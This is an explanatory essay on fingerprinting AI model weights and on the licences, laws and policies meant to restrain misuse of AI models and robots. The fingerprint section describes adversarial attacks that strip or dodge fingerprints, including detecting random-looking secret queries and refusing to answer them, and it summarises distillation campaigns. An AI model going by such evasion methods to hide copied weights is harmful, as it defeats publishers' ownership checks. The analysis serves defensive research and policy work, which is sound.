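A fingerprint helps a publisher show that another company's product contains the publisher's weights, which may matter if that company has broken the licence. It doesn't prevent anyone from using the model.

Some fingerprints are calculated from a model's existing weights. *SELF* (2025) describes one that uses singular values, which measure how strongly a table of weights stretches its inputs in different directions. A table with the rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) has singular values of 3 and 1, and swapping the rows doesn't change them. A copier therefore can't remove the fingerprint just by rearranging the weights.

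*SELF* also tests its method against fine-tuning, the removal of parts of the model, and attempts to make a copy resemble an unrelated model. The method works only if the publisher can read the suspected copy's weights, which a company can keep hidden by offering the copy only through an API.

In such cases, the publisher can use a fingerprint that shows up in the model's answers. It might train the model to give a particular reply to each of several secret questions, then ask the suspected copy those questions. It can also use non-transferable learning to make the model fail whenever an input contains a secret pattern.

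### How strong is a match?

An unrelated model may give some of the expected replies by chance. If the publisher asks n secret questions and an unrelated model has a probability p of matching each one, the probability of at least k matches is

P = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions out of n.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that there are ten questions and an unrelated model has a 1% chance of matching on each. If the publisher required three matches, an unrelated model would reach that threshold about once in 8,800 tests, so checking 10,000 such models would produce about one false match on average. If it required five, the chance for each model would fall to about one in 41 million, and a false accusation would be very unlikely even after 10,000 checks.

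This calculation is valid only under three conditions. The publisher must measure p on models it knows to be unrelated, because models trained on similar text often give similar answers. The matches must be independent. The publisher must also fix the questions and replies before it examines the suspect, preferably by depositing them with someone else. Otherwise it could search thousands of answers and pick the ones that happen to agree.

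### Fingerprints against someone who wants them gone

Most fingerprints survive ordinary use fairly well. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that most of its marked models kept their fingerprints after fine-tuning on two common datasets, one of general instructions and one of medical conversations. The fingerprints also still worked after compression, which stores each weight with fewer digits. The method's developers ran these tests themselves, and neither change was designed to defeat the fingerprint.

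*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) describes a harder test, in which an adversary expects a fingerprint and tries to defeat it. It identifies four weaknesses that existing methods share. Attacks on a method called ChainHash succeeded 100% of the time. Some other fingerprints rely on secret questions made of random-looking text. A company that runs a stolen model could detect these questions, because they hardly resemble anything a customer would write, and avoid answering them.

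The adversary may not need to retrain the model. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, distinguishes removal through further training from removal while the model is in use. Removal during use leaves the weights unchanged, so it can take a tiny fraction of the resources needed to train a new model. A publisher that finds no match therefore can't conclude that the suspect is innocent, although a match that passes a strict test is still strong evidence of copying.

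A fingerprint in the weights also doesn't help against distillation, because the student model has its own weights. Only a mark in the teacher's answers, such as an output watermark, could carry over to the student.

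## Do licences and laws restrain use where no lock does?

Since DJI withdrew its flight blocks, an American drone pilot who dismisses DJI's warning near an airport faces no obstacle except the law. Many other restrictions never had a lock. A publisher of open weights relies on its licence to restrict use, and a robot maker that doesn't want its machines armed relies on a contract or a promise.

### The pledge against arming robots

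In October 2022, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree published an open letter pledging not to weaponize their general-purpose robots or the software that runs them, and "we will not support others to do so" (Fortune, 2022). The letter was a response to online videos of people who had put weapons on commercial robots, including Boston Dynamics' Spot, according to *Major Robotics Vendors Sign Letter Denouncing Weaponizing General-Purpose Robots* (Contreras, 2022). Robert Playter, then the head of Boston Dynamics, also called for "policy that prohibits bad actors from misusing" the technology, in a statement reprinted by The Robot Report.

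The six companies promised to review customers' intended uses where possible and to explore technical safeguards, but they set no penalty and appointed nobody to check. They also did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and policing. Ghost Robotics, whose Vision 60 robot had appeared with a rifle at a US Army trade show in 2021, did not sign.

Armed robot dogs kept appearing. By December 2022, a Chinese company had released a video of a drone dropping off a robot dog with a machine gun on its back (Michigan Tech, 2022), though it is unclear who made the dog. In May 2024, Chinese state television showed soldiers with rifle-carrying robot dogs at a joint exercise with Cambodia. Observers identified the dogs as Unitree's from their appearance. The same year, the American company Throwflame began selling a robot dog with a flamethrower for $9,420. That dog also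 closely resembled a Unitree model.

Unitree may have kept its pledge even though other people armed its robots. The company has denied selling robots to the Chinese military, and an army or a flamethrower company can buy them from a dealer. The pledge doesn't bind customers, and the clearest penalty in Unitree's published terms is the loss of a warranty.

### An armed Spot in an art gallery

Boston Dynamics had a stronger position than Unitree in a dispute of its own in February 2021. The American art group MSCHF bought a Spot, mounted a paintball gun on it and announced that members of the public would steer it by phone through a gallery and shoot at the contents. Boston Dynamics condemned the plan. According to MSCHF, the company offered two more Spots for free if the group took the gun off. MSCHF refused, and warned its audience that Boston Dynamics had a way to override the robot, which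 would be the reason if it suddenly stopped working.

The show went ahead on 24 February. Boston Dynamics could refuse to renew the robot's licence, but that would take effect only at the next renewal, too late to prevent a one-day event. The threat is more serious for a business that needs its robot every day for years.

MSCHF had also advertised its plan weeks before a lawyer would have had to prove a breach. If someone armed a Spot in private, Boston Dynamics would not know to refuse a renewal.

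### A military model built on Llama

Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models under a licence that forbids military use. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT. They started with an early Llama model with 13 billion weights and trained it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue.

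Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised. It could not stop the use by closing an account or switching off a server, and a lawsuit against a Chinese military academy would have had little chance of success. Outsiders learned of ChatBIT from a paper the researchers published, and a user who wanted to hide a breach would not publish one.

The case is good evidence that the licence didn't prevent the use, but it gives little indication of how much the Chinese military gained. Meta called the model outdated, and 100,000 records is a small training set. A few days after the report, Meta changed its policy to let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama.

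### Licences that vanish between model and application

ChatBIT was one conspicuous breach, but *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how often ordinary developers follow licence terms. The researchers collected records of 1.6 million models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, and selected 9,112 popular ones. They then searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, for Python programs that ran these models. They found 136,375 repositories containing such programs and compared each one's licence with the licence of the model it used.

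Of 362,424 links between a model and a repository, 128,568 (35.5%) broke the model's licence by the team's rules. Most of these involved licences written for machine learning, which ban particular uses. Only 0.4% of repositories complied with such a licence. Developers had usually put the whole program under a permissive licence, which allows almost anything as long as the user credits the author.

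The 35.5% figure depends heavily on one rule. Many machine-learning licences require an application to include the original terms, even if its own code has a different licence, and 84.9% of the violations were permissively licensed programs built on such models. Under the European Commission's compatibility table, which doesn't cover these licences, only 3.2% of the links were violations. It's also debatable whether the rule applies to a program that contains no weights and only downloads the model when it runs. Jewitt and colleagues estimate that developers could fix 86.4% of the conflicts by choosing a different licence, which suggests that many of the conflicts come from carelessness.

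The same team's follow-up, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), found a somewhat higher survival rate. It followed 232,270 chains from training data through a model to an application, and machine-learning licences survived the step from model to application in 4.2% of cases. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has a licence that bans some uses, but 314 of the 321 applications with a known licence dropped it. The study covers only models whose publishers declare their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face, so its figures don't describe the whole site.

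*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined two million models on Hugging Face, many of them altered versions of others, and found that licences tended to drift from restrictive to permissive from one version to the next. Llama's and Gemma's licences typically appeared early in a family of models, with looser ones appearing on later descendants.

These studies compare labels, so they don't show that anyone used StarCoder for surveillance or another banned purpose. Jewitt and colleagues write that "a restrictive license is not enforcement". A developer doesn't cancel a publisher's terms by leaving them out, but people who have never seen those terms can't knowingly follow them.

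### What US law adds to a lock

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 American law, generally makes it illegal to circumvent a measure that "effectively controls access to" a copyrighted work, as U.S. Copyright Office (2024) explains. A robot's firmware is a copyrighted work, so owners can break this law by decrypting software they have paid for. The ban applies even if they never infringe copyright, according to DOTmed, a trade publication for medical equipment.

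The law therefore strengthens locks, including weak ones, but doesn't help a maker that has only a contract. Its reach is uncertain. In 2004, a federal appeals court rejected a claim by the printer maker Lexmark against a company whose chips let other firms refill Lexmark cartridges. One reason was that anyone who bought the printer could read the protected program directly from its memory. By that reasoning, Unitree would struggle to invoke section 1201 over Go2 firmware that anyone could copy through a USB port. Another court decided the same year that circumvention must have a connection to copyright infringement, but a third disagreed in 2010. Whether copyright protects a model's weights is unsettled, so the law may not cover an encrypted model file either.

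Congress wrote some permanent exceptions into the law, including one for making independently written programs work with a locked product. The developers of the Go1 kit might have been able to rely on that exception. The Librarian of Congress can also grant temporary exemptions every three years. The table shows how the current exemptions, listed in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026), apply to the products in earlier sections. Courts haven't ruled on most of these cases.

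| What someone wants to do | Nearest temporary exemption | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Repair a robot vacuum | Repair of consumer devices | Probably |
| Run other programs on a robot dog | "Jailbreaking" of phones, televisions, voice assistants and routers | No, the list doesn't include robots |
| Remove a drone's height limit | Repair of consumer devices | Probably not, because this isn't a repair |
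| Switch on a car's disabled feature | Repair or modification of vehicles | Possibly, if the modification is lawful |
| Repair a factory robot | None for industrial equipment | No |
| Look for security flaws in a robot | Good-faith security research | Yes, if the researcher acquired the robot lawfully |
| Sell an unlocking tool | None | No |

The last row matters most for a class break. Section 1201 separately bans trafficking in circumvention tools, and the temporary exemptions "apply only to the conduct of circumventing", according to the U.S. Copyright Office (2021). An owner may therefore be allowed to open a lock even though nobody is allowed to sell them the tool, and few owners can glitch a chip themselves.

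### The refused exemption for AI research

In 2023, a petitioner asked for an exemption to let researchers bypass the protections on generative AI models and study the models' biases (IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Section 1201 NPRM Includes Petitions for New Exemptions*, 2023). Supporters widened the request to research on "trustworthiness", which would have covered other kinds of harmful output. The Copyright Office refused the exemption in October 2024 (IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024).

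In its *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that the researchers' main obstacles, such as account rules and rate limits, came from the providers' control of their own services, not from section 1201. This is a reasonable reading of the law, but it doesn't help the researchers. A provider can keep a researcher's account closed even if an exemption protects the researcher from a lawsuit. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, left many of the wider issues raised that year to Congress and other agencies.

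Security research on a device is in a better position, as it has an exemption that the U.S. Copyright Office intends to renew in the current round, which will set the rules for October 2027 to October 2030. According to the Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), it received 43 renewal petitions and plans to recommend immediate renewal of every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. That exemption now has to go through the full process, with first comments due on 7 December 2026.

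That dispute could matter to robot owners later. On 1 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the medical exemption against a challenge by manufacturers. It accepted that the software was mainly functional and that repairs did not harm the market for it (Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center, *Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance v. Library of Congress*, 2026). Eight weeks later, the Copyright Office found that new industry evidence might make the Office's earlier record unreliable. The manufacturers had argued that their diagnostic software is a separate product from the software that runs the machine, with its own lock and licence (Gayed, *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, 2026). A robot maker that sells servicing software separately could make the same argument.

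### Sellers, repairers and testers

Section 1201 works best against people who sell unlocking tools for profit. A deliberate first offence for commercial gain carries up to five years in prison. In 2022, an American court sentenced Gary Bowser, a member of a group that sold devices for unlocking Nintendo consoles, to 40 months. Such a sentence may deter a shop or repair chain that would otherwise offer unlocking to thousands of owners. Deterring these businesses keeps the cost of opening each further unit (c in the cost formula) from falling as far as the technology would allow.

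The law is less effective against software given away for free and sellers abroad. The Go1 kit was free, and Coptersafe sold its drone modifications from Russia. The criminal penalties apply only to people acting for profit, though a maker can still sue someone who gives a tool away.

The same law also discourages repairs. Trimedx, which services hospital equipment, told the Copyright Office that a lock had made it choose between the manufacturer's "inflated costs" and an unusable device, Gayed reports. Trimedx and the manufacturers compete for this work, so both have an interest in the outcome. Nathan Proctor, who leads a repair campaign at the consumer group PIRG, wrote in TechNation that makers of products "from tablets to tractors" use copyright law to stop owners from repairing them.

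Independent testers have to consider the legal risk even when prosecution is unlikely. The cryptographer Matthew Green, who later reported the flaw in encrypted reasoning blocks, sued the US government in 2016 because he feared that section 1201 would make his research and a planned book illegal. Six years later, in 2022, an appeals court refused to suspend the law for him, after the government conceded that the book would not break it. In *Anti-Circumvention Laws Raise the Cost of Knowledge*, Stoltz (2026) makes a similar complaint on behalf of researchers and journalists who analyse large amounts of web material.

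Nobody seems to have measured how much the law deters repair or research across robots. Researchers have published plenty of flaws in Unitree's machines and in robot vacuums, so the law hasn't stopped such testing. But when it leads a repair shop not to offer a service, or a student to pick a safer topic, there is no record to count.

### European rules on owners and makers

European Union law gives owners more freedom to study software. Under the Software Directive of 2009, a lawful user may observe and test a program to learn how it works, and may decompile it (turn machine code back into something readable) if this is necessary to make another program work with it. A contract can't take these rights away. The directive's ban on circumvention covers distributing tools made solely for that purpose or possessing them commercially, but not an owner working on one machine.

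In October 2024, the EU's highest court ruled on Datel's software, which removed limits in PlayStation games by changing values in the console's working memory, without changing Sony's code. The court decided that the directive does not protect such values. An owner who changes a robot's permission setting in memory might use the same argument, but one who patches the program itself, as Qu and colleagues did with the G1 AIR, probably couldn't.

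The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 EU regulation, puts duties on makers instead of owners. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and send a fuller notice within 72 hours. From 11 December 2027, makers must not sell connected products with known exploitable flaws, and must normally provide security updates for at least five years. Fines for breaking the main requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

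These duties address the problem shown by the robot database, in which researchers could confirm fixes for only about half of the flaws. Hypershell's refusal to accept reports about its exoskeleton would be hard to defend under them, as would Unitree's unsigned updates. The regulation requires protection against changes that the user has not authorised, so it doesn't oblige a maker to lock the owner out. But a fix that stops strangers from exploiting a flaw will usually stop owners from using it too, although the regulation lets users opt out of automatic updates.

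### Can a provider enforce a ban on training?

No court appears to have decided whether an AI provider can enforce its ban on training competing models. Decisions about copying websites suggest some of the likely arguments.

Copyright gives a provider little control over how its model's output is used. American copyright requires a human author, so text that a model writes on its own generally has no protection. Anthropic and OpenAI also assign their rights in the output to the customer. Providers are left to rely on their contracts, but Henderson and Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that many contract terms restricting use may be unenforceable, partly because a company shouldn't be able to use a contract to recreate a right that copyright law denies it. A California judge used similar reasoning in 2024 when he dismissed a claim by the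 social network X against Bright Data, a company that had copied public posts by X's users.

Other decisions favour providers. In 2022, a court found that the data company hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by copying profiles, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment. LinkedIn had an advantage over X because hiQ had agreed to the terms and used fake accounts. Distillers who open accounts under false names do both too.

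Trade secret law might also apply, although it normally allows people to reverse engineer a product they have bought. In 2020, an American appeals court accepted that using an automated program to copy millions of life insurance quotes could be improper, even though anyone could request a single quote for free. A provider could argue that a campaign of millions of exchanges with its model is similar. It would still have to show that the model's answers revealed a secret, which is harder when it sells those answers to the public.

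Some companies have tried to use section 1201 to stop copying from websites. Google sued SerpApi, which collects Google's search results, under that section. A judge dismissed the suit in July 2026 but allowed Google to refile, according to Techdirt. If a later version succeeds, AI providers might argue that their account checks are access controls too, although those checks would still have to protect a copyrighted work.

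A ban on training models on a provider's answers is most useful against an established company that accepted the terms in its own name and has assets where the provider can sue. It is much weaker against a Chinese laboratory that bought its access from a reseller. Even a provider that wins must prove how much money the copying cost it, and nobody outside the laboratories knows how much the answers improved their models. Closing the account is quicker than suing, and the contract at least gives the provider a clear right to do it.

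### Government action on distillation

The American government has begun to treat distillation by foreign rivals as a matter of national security. On 23 April 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent government departments a memorandum, NSTM-4. In a passage quoted by Asia Times, the office accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to extract abilities from American models.

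NSTM-4 directed departments to share intelligence with AI companies, help them improve their defences and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The Next Web (2026) pointed out that the document is a policy statement without the force of a regulation and that it announced no sanctions. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's campaign against Claude continued into July.

Congress was considering a stronger measure, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced on 15 April and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a week later. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), the bill would require the government to assess extraction attacks and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them. Both chambers still have to pass the bill before it can become law.

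In June, President Trump signed another memorandum, NSPM-11, directing national security agencies to guard advanced models against foreign theft, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). It specifically mentions distillation attacks, according to Bluhm's *NSPM-11 Elevates AI Security from Best Practice to National Security Requirement* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells AI security.

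Sanctions could work where a contract doesn't, because they apply whether or not a Chinese laboratory has accepted any terms. They would hurt most if the laboratory needed something that American companies sell. *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), from the American policy institute IAPS, therefore recommends that the US government tie its response to advanced chip access. But the government would first have to identify which company was behind a reseller's accounts.

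### The American measure on foreign robots

The US government has restricted sales of robots instead of their use. On 28 July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment it considers a security threat. Most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before anyone can import or sell them in the United States, and new models of equipment on the list effectively can't get it (Cleary Gottlieb, *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List*, 2026).

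The FCC (2026) applies this measure to mobile robots such as humanoids and robot dogs "regardless of the nationality of origin", though many people describe it as a measure against Chinese robots. An American company that builds its robots abroad faces the same test as Unitree. To count as domestic, a robot needs more than 65% American components by cost, rising to 75% in 2029, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*. The measure also covers warehouse robots, delivery robots and heavier household robots.

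The law firm Sidley (2026) notes that the government based its decision partly on a 2026 flaw that had exposed camera pictures and floor plans from thousands of household robots, a description that fits DJI's Romo. Wireless Estimator's *FCC adds foreign-made robots, power inverters to covered list* mentions reports that two flaws in Unitree's robots also contributed. One was the Bluetooth flaw that Makris and Finisterre found. The other was a hidden remote-access service on the Go1 that connected to servers in China. Researchers had found it running on the networks of several universities, including MIT and Princeton.

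Two bills would limit what the government itself can buy. The American Security Robotics Act, introduced in March, would restrict federal use of Chinese ground robots, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Proposed Chinese Robot Ban Is Latest U.S. Tech Sovereignty Move* (2026). The defence bill that the House passed on 22 July would stop the Pentagon from buying humanoid robots from foreign adversaries.

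The FCC measure can keep new foreign models off the American market more reliably than a pledge can keep weapons off robots, because importers are easier to check than owners. But it is based on where a robot was built, which is a poor substitute for testing it. It bars a new foreign robot that has signed updates and its own key, but allows an American one that shares a key with its whole fleet. Robots that the FCC authorised before 28 July keep their authorisation, so the Unitree dogs and humanoids already in American homes and laboratories are as easy to unlock as before.
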